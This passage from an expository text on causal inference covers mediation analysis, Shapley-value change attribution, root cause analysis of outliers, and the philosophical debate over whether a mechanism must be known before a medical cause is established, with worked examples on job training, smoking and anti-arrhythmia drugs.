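Cox and Wermuth (2004), in *Causality*, distinguish three levels of causal claim. A *zero-level* claim is that a cause and a later response stay associated after researchers take other relevant features into account. Those features can't include anything the cause may have changed. In a trial of a heart treatment, for example, comparing only patients who had the same blood pressure three months later could hide part of the treatment's effect. A *first-level* claim compares what would happen to the same people under different interventions, and most statistical work in epidemiology aims at this. A *second-level* claim explains how an established dependence arose, by describing the process that generated it. (Pearl's highest level is different, since it concerns what would have happened in a particular case.)

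Evidence for a second-level claim usually comes from several sources, such as laboratory experiments and basic physics. Cox and Wermuth regard these explanations as provisional, because any process may have a deeper explanation. They also find an explanation more convincing if researchers proposed it before examining the data. How much of the process researchers need to know depends on their field. An epidemiologist may want only a risk factor to base public health advice on, while a sociologist may want the whole process that links parents' social class to their children's lives.

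In *Causality in the Social Sciences*, Russo, Wunsch and Mouchart (2018) treat the search for mechanisms as the purpose of a model. They take explanation to mean breaking a complicated mechanism into simpler ones. To do this, they write the joint distribution of the variables as a product of conditional distributions, one for each variable, and interpret each as a sub-mechanism. Their example is a study of contraception in African cities. A woman's education might affect her use of contraception through her history of partnership and childbearing, or through social and cultural influences such as relations between men and women.

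Splitting a distribution doesn't explain anything by itself, because the rules of probability allow any order. We could describe the towns in the earlier example as accurately from temperature to altitude as from altitude to temperature. Russo and colleagues use background knowledge to choose the order. They also require each factor to be stable across the population. If smoking affected heart disease differently in Portugal and Finland, a single figure for Europe would not describe one mechanism. Data can also limit the analysis. The contraception surveys covered partnership and childbearing fairly well but had only poor measures of relations between men and women, so the researchers could not examine both paths equally well.

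### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a town offers unemployed people a training course. The course helps some of them earn a certificate, which employers value, and it also introduces them to employers. Without the course, 20% of people would earn the certificate. With it, 60% would. The chance of finding a job depends on both the course and the certificate:

| | No certificate | Certificate |
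|---|---|---|
| No course | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Course | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Without the course, 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 of people find a job. With it, 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56 do. The *total effect* of the course is the difference, 0.38.

To divide this effect, let T be 1 for people who take the course and 0 for the others. M(t) is whether a person would earn a certificate if somebody set T to t, and Y(t, m) is whether they would find a job if somebody set T to t and their certificate to m. E stands for the average over everyone. The *natural direct effect* comes from giving people the course while leaving each of them with the certificate, or lack of one, that they would have had without it:

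NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The *natural indirect effect* comes from withholding the course while giving each person the certificate, or lack of one, that they would have had with it:

NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

Both definitions include an average that we can't observe. Pearl's *mediation formula*, from 2001, calculates it from ordinary data:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y | T = 1, M = m] × P(M = m | T = 0)

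The formula takes the job rates of people who took the course and averages them using the certificate rates of people who didn't. The result is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Exchanging the two groups gives E[Y(0, M(1))] = 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34. We now have a job rate for all four combinations:

| Share of people with a certificate | Job rates as without the course | Job rates as with the course |
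|---|---|---|
| 20%, as without the course | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 60%, as with the course | 0.34 | 0.56 |

The direct effect is 0.32 − 0.18 = 0.14 and the indirect effect is 0.34 − 0.18 = 0.16. They add up to 0.30, and the remaining 0.08 of the total effect comes from interaction. A certificate raises the chance of a job by 0.4 for people without the course and by 0.6 for people with it. The extra 0.2 applies to the additional 40% of people who earn a certificate because of the course, and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Nothing about the town determines which path the 0.08 belongs to. Some statisticians include it in the indirect effect, which then becomes 0.56 − 0.32 = 0.24.

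### What the formula assumes

The mediation formula requires that no unmeasured factor affect both who takes the course and who earns a certificate or finds a job. Assigning places by coin toss meets this requirement. The formula also requires that no unmeasured factor affect both certificates and jobs, which the coin toss doesn't ensure. Motivated people, for example, may be more likely both to pass an exam and to impress an employer. In principle, officials could solve this problem by handing out certificates at random too.

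A further assumption is that M(0) is independent of Y(1, m). This means that whether people would earn a certificate without the course must not help predict whether they would find a job if they took the course and their certificate status were set to any given value. Statisticians call this a *cross-world* assumption because it relates what a person would do in two situations that can't both occur. Wang and colleagues explain that the assumption holds in a structural causal model with independent noise terms but doesn't follow from a causal graph alone. They also show that independent noise is a strong assumption. In a model with three yes-or-no variables, specifying how all the potential outcomes are distributed takes 127 numbers. Assuming no unmeasured confounding, which is enough to estimate an average effect, reduces this to 123, while assuming independent noise reduces it to 19.

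In the training example, the natural direct effect depends heavily on the cross-world assumption. Suppose officials assign both courses and certificates at random and find exactly the job rates given above. The average of Y(1, M(0)) could still be anything from 0 to 0.4. It would be 0.4 if the 20% of people who would earn a certificate without the course would all find jobs with the course and a certificate, and the 20% who would find jobs with the course but no certificate were all among the other people. It would be 0 if none of the people who would earn a certificate without the course would find jobs with both, and everyone who would find a job with the course but no certificate were among them. The direct effect could therefore be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.22, although the formula gives 0.14.

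One could try to observe M(0) by seeing who earns a certificate without the course before sending everyone on it. As with giving the same patient a drug twice, this works only if people don't change in the meantime.

The problem is worse if the course affects something that influences both certificates and jobs. Suppose the course makes people more confident, which helps them in exams and interviews. To calculate Y(1, M(0)), we would need a person's confidence without the course for the exam and their confidence with it for the interview. In a trial, we can measure only one of these for each person.

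### Objections to natural effects

The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland defined these effects in 1992 and showed that if treatment and mediator interact, even a trial that randomises both can't separate the direct effect from the indirect one. Such a trial can still measure the treatment's effect with the mediator held at a fixed value. The course would raise the job rate from 0.1 to 0.2 if the town abolished the certificate, and from 0.5 to 0.8 if the town gave everyone a certificate. These *controlled direct effects* of 0.1 and 0.3 are useful to an official who is considering either policy, but they don't divide the total effect of 0.38 into parts.

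Donald Rubin, who developed much of the modern theory of potential outcomes, argued in 2004 that direct and indirect effects are usually too ill-defined to be useful. For someone who would earn a certificate only with the course, Y(1, M(0)) describes an outcome that neither taking nor skipping the course could produce. Rubin preferred to study people whose mediator would be the same either way. If the course helps them, it must do so through something other than the certificate. But if the course never prevents anyone from earning a certificate, this group consists of the 20% who would always earn one and the 40% who never would. It leaves out the 40% who would earn one only with the course, the only people for whom the certificate could carry any of the course's effect.

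The political scientists Donald Green, Shang Ha and John Bullock raised more practical objections in 2010. An experimenter who tries to change one mediator often changes others. Effects also differ between people, which can make an indirect effect appear where none exists. Suppose that for half the people in the town, the course raises the chance of earning a certificate by 0.8, but the certificate doesn't help them find a job. For the other half, the course has no effect on certificates, but a certificate raises the chance of finding a job by 0.8. On average, the course raises the certificate rate by 0.4 and a certificate raises the job rate by 0.4. Multiplying the two gives 0.16, the same indirect effect as before, even though the course doesn't help anyone find a job through the certificate.

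A researcher who knew which half each person belonged to could do the calculation separately for each half and get zero both times. Green and his colleagues therefore thought mediation could be studied, though it would take a long series of experiments on different mediators and different kinds of people. They also thought researchers shouldn't dismiss experiments that establish an effect but don't explain it.

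### Two replies

Kosuke Imai and colleagues calculate how wrong the assumptions would have to be to overturn a result. A simple version of their *sensitivity analysis* uses one linear equation for the mediator and another for the outcome, with ρ as the correlation between the two equations' noise terms. The usual analysis assumes that ρ is zero, but an unmeasured factor that raises both the mediator and the outcome, such as motivation, would make it positive. The estimated indirect effect falls to zero when ρ equals the correlation that remains between mediator and outcome among people with the same treatment. If that correlation is 0.3, hidden factors that make ρ 0.3 could account for the whole estimated effect.

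The analysis shows how weak a result is, but readers must still judge whether hidden factors that strong are likely. This simple version also assumes that the coefficients are the same for everyone, so it doesn't cover a town with two kinds of people. It also doesn't cover a factor, such as confidence, that the course itself changes.

Robins and Thomas Richardson proposed dividing the treatment instead. Suppose nicotine raises the risk of a heart attack only by raising blood pressure, while the other substances in smoke raise the risk without affecting blood pressure. The direct effect of smoking would then be the effect of smoking cigarettes without nicotine. A manufacturer could make such cigarettes and researchers could test them, so nobody would have to imagine a person who both smokes and doesn't smoke. Statisticians call the effects of the two components *separable effects*.

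The training course also has two components, exam coaching and introductions to employers. If coaching affects jobs only through certificates, and introductions don't affect certificates, the mediation formula predicts a job rate of 0.34 with coaching alone and 0.32 with introductions alone. A trial that offered each component separately could prove these predictions wrong, which no trial of the whole course could do. This reply works best for treatments whose components can be given separately.

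### Genes, smoking and lung cancer

Genetic studies found that certain variants on chromosome 15 raise the risk of lung cancer. The same variants also make people more dependent on nicotine, so they might cause cancer only by making people smoke more. In 2012 Tyler VanderWeele and colleagues tested this with a Massachusetts General Hospital study that compared people with and without lung cancer, and then with data from three other lung cancer studies. In their model, the variant served as the treatment and the number of cigarettes smoked per day as the mediator, and the two could interact.

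Combining the studies, the researchers estimated that the direct effect of one variant multiplied the odds of lung cancer by 1.26, while its indirect effect, through the number of cigarettes smoked, multiplied them by only 1.01. The indirect effect accounted for about 3% of the increased risk. People often misreport how much they smoke, but allowing for large errors raised that share only to 12.5%.

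An effect is direct only relative to the mediator that researchers measured. The number of cigarettes is an imperfect measure of exposure to smoke, because two people who each smoke 20 a day can inhale very different amounts. In another study from 2012, Marcus Munafò and colleagues measured smokers' levels of cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. The variants were much more closely related to cotinine than to the number of cigarettes. The researchers concluded that the variants probably raise the risk of cancer largely or entirely through exposure to tobacco. Both results can be correct, since most of the effect may bypass the number of cigarettes but still depend on how much smoke people inhale.

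### Dividing a change between two years

The job rates in the training example can also describe a change over time. Suppose that 20% of job seekers had a certificate last year and 60% have one this year. Over the same period, employers' chance of hiring a job seeker rose from 0.1 to 0.2 for people without a certificate and from 0.5 to 0.8 for people with one. The overall job rate rose from 0.18 to 0.56. Two mechanisms changed, the one that produces certificates and the one that produces jobs, and we want to know how much each contributed to the rise of 0.38.

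Budhathoki and colleagues replace last year's mechanisms with this year's one at a time and record how much the outcome changes at each step. This relies on modularity and uses the same four job rates as the mediation analysis. The result depends on the order:

| Order of replacement | Contribution of certificates | Contribution of hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates first | 0.34 − 0.18 = 0.16 | 0.56 − 0.34 = 0.22 |
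| Hiring first | 0.56 − 0.32 = 0.24 | 0.32 − 0.18 = 0.14 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Budhathoki and colleagues use the average, which is an example of a *Shapley value*. Lloyd Shapley introduced this value in 1953 as a way to share a payoff among cooperating players. It is the only rule that satisfies all four of his conditions. The shares must add up to the whole payoff. Two players who always make the same difference must get the same share, and a player who never makes a difference must get nothing. If the payoff is the sum of two smaller payoffs, each player's share must be the sum of their shares in those.

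Averaging gives every order equal weight. With two mechanisms, this splits the interaction of 0.08 evenly, adding 0.04 to each mechanism's share. Equal weighting makes sense for players, who may complain about an unfair share, but that reason doesn't apply to mechanisms. For them it is a convention, and other figures may be more useful for a particular decision. For example, if employers returned to last year's hiring, the job rate would fall by 0.22. If the share of people with certificates returned to last year's level instead, the job rate would fall by 0.24. These figures add up to 0.46, more than the whole rise, because undoing either change also removes the interaction.

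### Choosing an order

*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) describes both the averaging method and an alternative that replaces the mechanisms in causal order. Certificates come before jobs, so certificates contribute 0.16 and hiring contributes 0.22. If the two groups differ only in a randomly assigned treatment, this division gives the natural indirect and direct effects, with the interaction included in the direct effect. Following the causal order also takes much less computing. With ten mechanisms, it requires estimates for nine combinations that never occurred, compared with 1,022 for averaging.

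Their main contribution is a better way to estimate such combinations. To find the job rate with this year's certificates and last year's hiring, one can average last year's job rates of 0.1 and 0.5 using this year's certificate shares. Alternatively, one can average last year's individual outcomes, giving each certificate holder a weight of 3 and everyone else a weight of 0.5 so that the shares match this year's. Both methods give 0.34. The results can differ when there are many variables and the analyst has to estimate the job rates and the weights with statistical models. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues combine the two methods so that the result is correct in large samples as long as, for each mechanism, at least one of the two models, of the outcomes or of the weights, is correct.

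They applied this method to the difference in pay between men and women, which Budhathoki and colleagues had studied using American census records from 1994. Both teams assumed that education affects occupation and that both affect pay. The 1994 records show whether each of 30,718 people earned more than $50,000 a year. Nearly all of the difference in those records came from the mechanism for occupation, meaning that men and women with the same education did different jobs.

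Quintas-Martinez and colleagues used a 2015 survey of 18,137 employed men and 14,382 employed women. The women earned $7.91 an hour less on average, a difference of 24%. They had slightly more education, which narrowed the gap, but their occupations widened it by slightly more than that. Most of the gap came from the mechanism for pay, because women earned less than men with the same education and occupation. Among managers with a college degree, for example, the difference was $13.77 an hour.

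The two studies used different years, samples and measures of pay, so their results don't necessarily conflict. In the 2015 study, the mechanism for pay also includes the influence of everything the survey didn't record. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues mention work experience, discrimination and bargaining as possibilities. We can learn from the attribution that most of the gap arises after people enter their occupations, but not how it arises.

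Zhou and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2021 method, now argue against averaging when the causal order is known. Their main example is revenue, which is price multiplied by units sold, where the price affects how many units people buy. To add some figures, suppose that a shop raises its price from $10 to $12 and its sales fall from 100 units to 90. Revenue rises from $1,000 to $1,080. An analyst who ignores the link between price and sales would calculate that the fall in units cost $120 and the higher price brought in $200.

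Now suppose last year's relation between price and sales predicts sales of only 80 units at $12. The higher price alone would have reduced revenue by $40, to $960. Customers actually bought ten more units than predicted, which added $120. So the price rise reduced revenue and demand improved, the opposite of the first calculation's result. Zhou and colleagues use this rule in a system that covers more than 130 business measures. One analysis took 1.6 seconds, about 400 times faster than the averaging method.

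Taking account of the link between price and sales is clearly an improvement, but averaging can do this too. It would attribute a gain of $110 to demand and a loss of $30 to the price rise. Zhou and colleagues object that averaging includes impossible orders, but the causal order of two variables doesn't determine which of their mechanisms changed first. For example, customers may have become keener in January and the shop may have raised its price in June. In their simulations, Zhou and colleagues' method came closer to the true contributions than averaging did, but they had defined the true contributions by the causal order. The simulations therefore show that the method estimates the quantity it was designed to estimate, but not whether that is the right quantity.

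### When something unmeasured affects both variables

All of these methods can go wrong if a hidden factor affects both a cause and its effect. Suppose half of job seekers are motivated, and employers hire 90% of certificate holders who are motivated and 30% of those who aren't. Last year only motivated people earned certificates, so 90% of certificate holders found jobs. This year the exam is easier and everyone passes, so only 60% of certificate holders find jobs. Employers treat each group as before, but they appear to value certificates less.

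Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Conditional Independence* that several sets of changed mechanisms may then fit the same data. Perhaps only the exam changed, or hiring changed too. Sometimes the data can still settle the question. Imagine that 60% of all job seekers had both a certificate and a job last year, and that 50% have a certificate but no job this year. If neither the people nor the hiring had changed, at least 60% of job seekers would be people who find a job when they have a certificate, and at least 50% would be people who don't. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so hiring must have changed.

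This argument uses a test that Pearl published in 1995. The test works only when the figures are extreme enough, and such tests are difficult to derive for larger systems. Rahman and colleagues instead train neural networks to search for a pair of models, one for each period, that share every mechanism except those suspected of having changed. If no pair can reproduce both sets of data, some other mechanism must have changed. Allowing more mechanisms to differ always fits the data at least as well, so they look for the smallest sets that fit. On data from a test version of an online shop, their method ranked the true source of a fault first in 88% of cases, compared with 75% for the best competing method.

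### Tracing a single extreme event

Engineers often need to explain one unusual reading, such as an extreme flow in a river. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, extend the averaging method to such cases by dividing the event among the noise terms of the equations. Suppose the flow at a downstream station equals the flow at an upstream station plus whatever the tributaries add:

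Downstream := Upstream + Tributaries

The upstream flow and the inflow from the tributaries vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One day the upstream flow is 2 above normal and the tributaries add 1 more than usual, so the downstream flow is 3 above normal. A downstream flow at least that high occurs on about one day in 59, while an upstream flow at least 2 above normal occurs on about one day in 44. An engineer who looked for the source of the extra water by picking the most unusual reading would therefore choose the downstream station, even though most of the water came from upstream.

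Janzing and colleagues measure how surprising an event is by the negative logarithm of its probability, which is about 4.1 for this downstream flow. They then measure how much this falls as one learns the value of each noise term. The chance of a downstream flow this high is about one in six if we know the upstream flow, and one in 44 if we know only what the tributaries added. Averaged over the two orders in which we could learn these values, the upstream flow accounts for about 3.0 of the 4.1 and the tributaries for about 1.1. The upstream share covers everything that happened above that station, so engineers would still have to find out whether the water came from rain, melting snow or a dam.

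In *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues applied the method to real cases of extreme river flow. The method requires the full equations, because the analyst has to work out the values of the noise terms on the day of the extreme flow. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) describes an alternative to averaging over orders. It moves all the noise terms gradually from typical values to their actual ones and adds up each term's contribution along the way. This avoids choosing an order, but the analyst has to choose the typical values.

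Recent methods need less knowledge of the system. After a fault, engineers may have only one or a few readings, too few to estimate how a mechanism has changed. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Orchard, Okati and colleagues, 2025) addresses this situation. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) deals with systems that contain feedback loops, without requiring the causal graph. If the equations are linear and a strong disturbance spreads in the usual way, the method produces a short list of possible sources, which contains the true ones and any of their direct causes that lie on a loop with them.

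## Must a mechanism be known before a cause is established?

The methods for dividing an outcome among mechanisms start from a causal graph, so researchers must first establish what causes what. They can often do this without knowing how a cause works, but some philosophers of medicine argue that they must still establish that some mechanism exists. Whether they must is a question about evidence, separate from the question of what explains an outcome.

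If "mechanism" means what a structural equation represents, establishing a cause already involves learning something about the mechanism. When researchers find in an experiment that changing the dose changes the recovery rate, they learn something about the equation for recovery. The dispute is about mechanisms in the biologists' sense, the parts and processes that connect a drug with a recovery.

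### The Russo–Williamson thesis

In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, Russo and Williamson (2007) proposed that to establish a causal claim in medicine, one must normally establish both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and that a mechanism accounts for the correlation.

In *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, Williamson (2019) explains that establishing a causal claim normally requires establishing both a correlation and a mechanism. The correlation must remain after researchers allow for *confounders*, such as common causes of the two variables. Researchers must also show that a mechanism exists, but they needn't know its details. A claim is established when it meets the standard for use as evidence for further claims, which is higher than the standard for acting on it as a precaution. The mechanism requirement has exceptions. For example, failing to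 treat a patient may cause a blood clot, although no process can start from a treatment that never happened.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which assesses what causes cancer, seems to reason this way. Two large studies linked the heaviest use of mobile phones with certain cancers. The agency judged the evidence for a mechanism weak, thought chance or bias the most likely explanation, and did not declare phones a cause.

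The thesis conflicts with common practice in evidence-based medicine, a movement that ranks evidence by the type of study it comes from. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine ranks reasoning from mechanisms lowest.

### Two arguments for the thesis

One argument for requiring a mechanism is that statistics alone may not show whether A causes B. A and B may be correlated because B causes A, because they have a common cause, or because doctors treated the groups being compared differently. Researchers may also have measured so many outcomes that one was bound to be correlated by chance, or A and B may both have risen over time for unrelated reasons, as coeliac disease and HIV did. Knowing about mechanisms can help to rule out such explanations.

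A correlation alone doesn't establish a cause, but evidence other than a known mechanism can supply what is missing. Random assignment guards against common causes, and keeping doctors from knowing which patients received the drug prevents them from treating the groups differently. Someone who knew nothing about the weather could set a barometer's needle by coin toss and learn that its readings don't cause storms.

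The other argument is that doctors use causal claims both to predict what a treatment will do, which requires a correlation, and to explain illnesses, which Russo and Williamson think requires an actual mechanism. A causal claim therefore implies that a correlation and a mechanism exist, so anyone who establishes the claim must establish both.

The philosopher Alex Broadbent accepts part of this argument. In *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011), he interprets "smoking causes lung cancer" as a claim that some mechanism connects the two. But we can have good reason to believe that something exists without knowing what it is, as when we know that something is holding up the floor. The argument therefore doesn't show that researchers must find the mechanism before establishing the cause. It also assumes that explanations require mechanisms, which is a separate dispute.

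### Smoking and lung cancer

Critics of the thesis often cite smoking, which researchers established as a cause of lung cancer before they knew the mechanism. In 1951, 34,440 male British doctors answered a questionnaire about their smoking, and researchers followed them for 20 years. Richard Doll and Richard Peto reported the results in 1976, when nobody had yet established how smoke causes the disease. After adjustment for age, lung cancer killed about 140 in every 100,000 cigarette smokers each year, compared with 10 in every 100,000 non-smokers.

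In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed how to test the suggestion that a gene might have made people prone to both smoking and cancer. To account for a fourteenfold difference in risk by itself, the gene would have to be at least 14 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. A defender of the thesis could cite the possibility of such a gene to argue that the cause wasn't yet established either, but this possibility can be tested without any information about how smoke affects the lungs.

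In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians considered whether a common cause could explain the link between smoking and lung cancer, and concluded that the evidence best fitted smoking itself being the cause. Its report suggested public education and restrictions on smoking in public places. Because false warnings waste money and damage public trust, it is more natural to think that the College considered the cause established than that it was merely taking precautions.

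### Semmelweis and the missing germs

Broadbent also discusses Ignaz Semmelweis, who worked in a Vienna hospital in the 1840s. Semmelweis concluded that medical students with dirty hands were causing childbed fever in one of two maternity wards, and that disinfecting their hands prevented it. Many doctors rejected this, mainly because they knew of no plausible way for hands to transmit the disease. Decades later, germ theory provided one.

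Russo and Williamson cite the Semmelweis case because doctors accepted his claim only once they had a mechanism. Broadbent replies that this may be true as history, but that requiring a mechanism would be a terrible rule. Under that rule, if nobody had ever discovered germs, we would still have to reject the claim, however many lives disinfection saved. Semmelweis's own theory, that decaying animal matter corrupted the blood, can't have justified his conclusion either, since we now think it was false.

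Broadbent also argues, more generally, that if we had to identify a cause's mechanism before accepting the cause, we could never know that anything caused anything. A mechanism contains further causes, and we would need to identify their mechanisms too. We would either reach causes with no discoverable mechanism or never finish. This is a strong objection to requiring the details of a mechanism, but not to requiring only evidence that one exists.

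### Weaker versions of the thesis

Illari (2011) argues in *Mechanistic evidence* that the thesis is ambiguous. "Mechanistic evidence" could mean evidence from a certain type of study, such as a laboratory experiment, or any evidence about a mechanism. The thesis also leaves unclear which mechanism the evidence must concern and how much evidence researchers need. Illari concludes that the thesis is true on some readings and false on others.

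Donald Gillies proposed in 2019 that the mechanism need only be plausible, meaning that general background knowledge supports it even if nobody has tested it directly. Smoking meets this condition because scientists knew by 1976 that smoke contains many chemicals, that some of these probably reach the lungs, and that certain chemicals can start tumours. But Semmelweis's claim is a problem for this version too, because what seems plausible depends on what people already believe, and many doctors then believed that bad air spread disease. Similarly, doctors more recently doubted that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* caused stomach ulcers because they thought bacteria couldn't survive in stomach acid.

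Williamson instead keeps the original thesis and argues that good clinical studies can themselves show that a mechanism exists. Suppose enough independent, well-conducted studies find a large correlation, and researchers can rule out bias, confounding, chance and non-causal connections. If nothing else counts against a mechanism, one variable must cause the other through some mechanism, even if nobody knows what it is. Williamson thinks studies alone rarely meet all these conditions.

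This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the thesis always requires laboratory work, but it makes the thesis much less demanding, because in such cases researchers infer the mechanism from the same evidence that establishes the cause. One can therefore combine the two versions. Evidence that makes a mechanism plausible may be enough to establish a cause, and once the cause is established, so is the existence of a mechanism. This combined version accommodates the case of smoking.

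A still more permissive version requires evidence of a correlation or of a mechanism, but not both. The strong correlations would therefore be enough in the cases of smoking and childbed fever. It is less clear whether evidence of a mechanism could ever be enough by itself.

### Drugs that steadied the heart and killed patients

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. The heart may then produce extra beats, in which its main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. These beats can develop into a fatal rhythm disturbance. In the 1980s, doctors gave patients drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting to prevent sudden deaths.

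The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how the researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients to see whether their extra heartbeats would stop. The drugs worked in 1,727 of them (75%). Only those patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. So the researchers had already confirmed the first step of the expected mechanism in every patient in the main trial.

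They stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, when too many patients died. Journal Watch (1991) reported the final totals, after an average of ten months. The deaths divide as follows:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

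The drugs raised the death rate from 3.5% to 8.3%. They suppressed extra beats but must also have affected the heart in some other, more harmful way.

The philosopher Jeremy Howick uses this case to argue that statistical evidence is better than mechanistic evidence. The case doesn't refute Russo and Williamson, who never claimed that a mechanism was enough without a correlation. But it is another example of a cause established without a known mechanism, since by 1991 the trial had established that the drugs killed patients and nobody knew how they did so.

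*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* reports that Bennett Holman interprets the case differently. He blames the influence of drug companies and denies that the case shows statistical evidence to be superior. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (2026) defends examining mechanistic studies alongside clinical ones against the charge that this is especially prone to bias. Commercial pressure may explain why so many doctors trusted the drugs, but it can't be the whole reason their prediction failed, because the drugs did suppress the extra beats.

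### Can a mechanism be enough?

*How to Be Evidence* (Fang 2026) argues that evidence of a mechanism is both necessary and sufficient to establish a cause. Knowing a mechanism means knowing the causal relations inside it, and we can derive the correlation between cause and effect from these relations. Trials may still suggest where to look for causes, and doctors may have to act before anyone knows the mechanism, as they did early in the Covid pandemic.

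But causal relations don't always produce a correlation. The heating controller described earlier cancels the effect of outdoor temperature on indoor temperature, although both paths between them are causal. We need to know every important path and its strength to derive the overall effect. Fang's claim is reasonable for a mechanism we know completely, but the doctors who prescribed flecainide could not tell that theirs was incomplete until someone ran the trial.

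When we do know every process, we can sometimes derive a surprising effect without an experiment. Asgari-Targhi, Asgari-Targhi and colleagues (2026), in *Causality and Scientific Inquiry*, argue that scientists rely too much on statistical models and should make more use of mathematical models of mechanisms. One of their examples is a standard model of predators and prey. With some figures added, the monthly changes might be:

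Change in squirrels = 0.5 × squirrels − 0.01 × squirrels × foxes

Change in foxes = 0.001 × squirrels × foxes − 0.2 × foxes

The number of foxes is steady when 0.001 × squirrels = 0.2, which means 200 squirrels. The number of squirrels is steady when there are 50 foxes. If hunters then shoot both animals at a rate of 0.1 a month, the steady number of squirrels rises by half, even though squirrels are being shot. This is because the foxes' death rate is now 0.3, so their numbers are steady only when there are 300 squirrels. The steady number of foxes falls to 40. This conclusion depends on the equations including everything that matters, which is easier to ensure for an imaginary wood than for a real system such as the human heart.

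### What evidence of mechanisms adds

Even when researchers don't need to know a mechanism, it can help them to rule out confounding. Pearl's best-known example involves smoking. Suppose that a hidden gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Suppose also that smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and that the gene affects tar only by making people smoke. The figures are invented:

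| | Share with tar | Cancer rate with tar | Cancer rate without tar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 90% | 16% | 6% |
| Non-smokers | 10% | 12% | 2% |

Overall, 15% of smokers and 3% of non-smokers get cancer. This difference of 12 percentage points combines the effects of smoking and the gene. But tar adds 10 points in both groups, and smoking raises the share of people with tar by 80 points. Smoking therefore raises the cancer rate by 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, and the gene accounts for the other 4. Researchers can calculate this without measuring the gene or making anyone smoke. The calculation would be wrong if smoking also caused cancer in ways that don't involve tar, so it relies on knowing the mechanism.

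Knowledge of a mechanism can also make up for limited studies of people. In 2002 the cancer agency had only limited human evidence that aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, causes cancer. The agency accepted it as a cause some years later, when there was little new human evidence but much stronger evidence of how the acid acts in the body. *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains* (2025) also observes that medical researchers have often reached sound conclusions about causes by finding consistent influences at several scales.

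Non-randomised studies and a well-understood mechanism may sometimes make a randomised trial unnecessary. Some newborn babies have lungs too immature to supply enough oxygen, and doctors can use a machine to oxygenate their blood outside the body. Early studies without randomisation suggested that this raised survival from about 20% to about 80%. Williamson agrees with the philosopher John Worrall that these figures, together with knowledge of the mechanism, were enough. Researchers still ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the control groups died. The case for the machine was better than the original case for the heart drugs because doctors had seen more babies survive, while the case for the drugs rested on an improvement in a sign that doctors expected to predict survival.

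Evidence against a mechanism can also outweigh a trial. In 2001 Leonard Leibovici published a tongue-in-cheek study of patients hospitalized with blood infections between 1990 and 1996. In 2000, someone said a prayer for a randomly chosen half of them, and the records showed that this half had had shorter fevers and hospital stays. Williamson argues that we should reject the apparent effect because established science rules out any mechanism by which a prayer could change the past. Semmelweis's critics, by contrast, didn't know how hands could spread disease but had no comparably strong evidence that hands couldn't.

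You can also reach this conclusion with probabilities. Suppose you think the odds that such prayer works are one in a million, and that the trial's result is 20 times as probable if it works as if it doesn't. The result should then raise the odds only to one in 50,000. Williamson objects that the starting odds are subjective, but deciding how firmly science excludes a mechanism also takes judgement.

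### Carrying a result to new patients

Doctors rarely treat the same kinds of people that researchers study, and toxicologists often have to rely on animals. A causal relation found in one population may not hold in another. Comparing mechanisms, as Daniel Steel recommends, can show whether it is likely to. Williamson describes several cases in which the cancer agency did this:

- Benzo[a]pyrene is a chemical that causes cancer in animals. No human studies had measured both exposure to it and cancer, but there was excellent evidence that it acts similarly in animals and people. The agency accepted it as a cause of cancer in humans.
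- d-Limonene causes cancer in male rats by a mechanism that involves a protein only they have, so the agency did not extend the result to humans.
- DEHP is a chemical that causes liver tumours in rats and mice. The agency lowered its rating of the danger to people in 2000, when the mechanism seemed irrelevant to humans. It raised the rating again in 2011, after evidence emerged of other pathways that might matter in humans.

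Even if two species share a mechanism, a cause may not have the same effect in both, because another mechanism may counteract it in one of them. In the early twentieth century, Nikolaj Anitschkow showed that cholesterol in food damages rabbits' arteries, and the process responsible also occurs in humans. But rats on a similar diet didn't develop this damage, which suggested that something in their bodies prevented it. Humans might have had the same protection, so the rabbit experiments didn't establish that cholesterol in food damages human arteries.

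Howick and colleagues object that this way of extending results is circular. They argue that if we knew enough about people to be sure their mechanism was similar, we wouldn't need the animal studies. Williamson replies that evidence can show that two mechanisms are similar without being enough on its own to establish the effect in people. Researchers also don't always need to know every step of a mechanism. The philosopher Francesco Guala describes experiments on auctions for oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico, in which large parts of the mechanism could remain unknown as long as there was good reason to think they were the same in the laboratory and in the real auctions.

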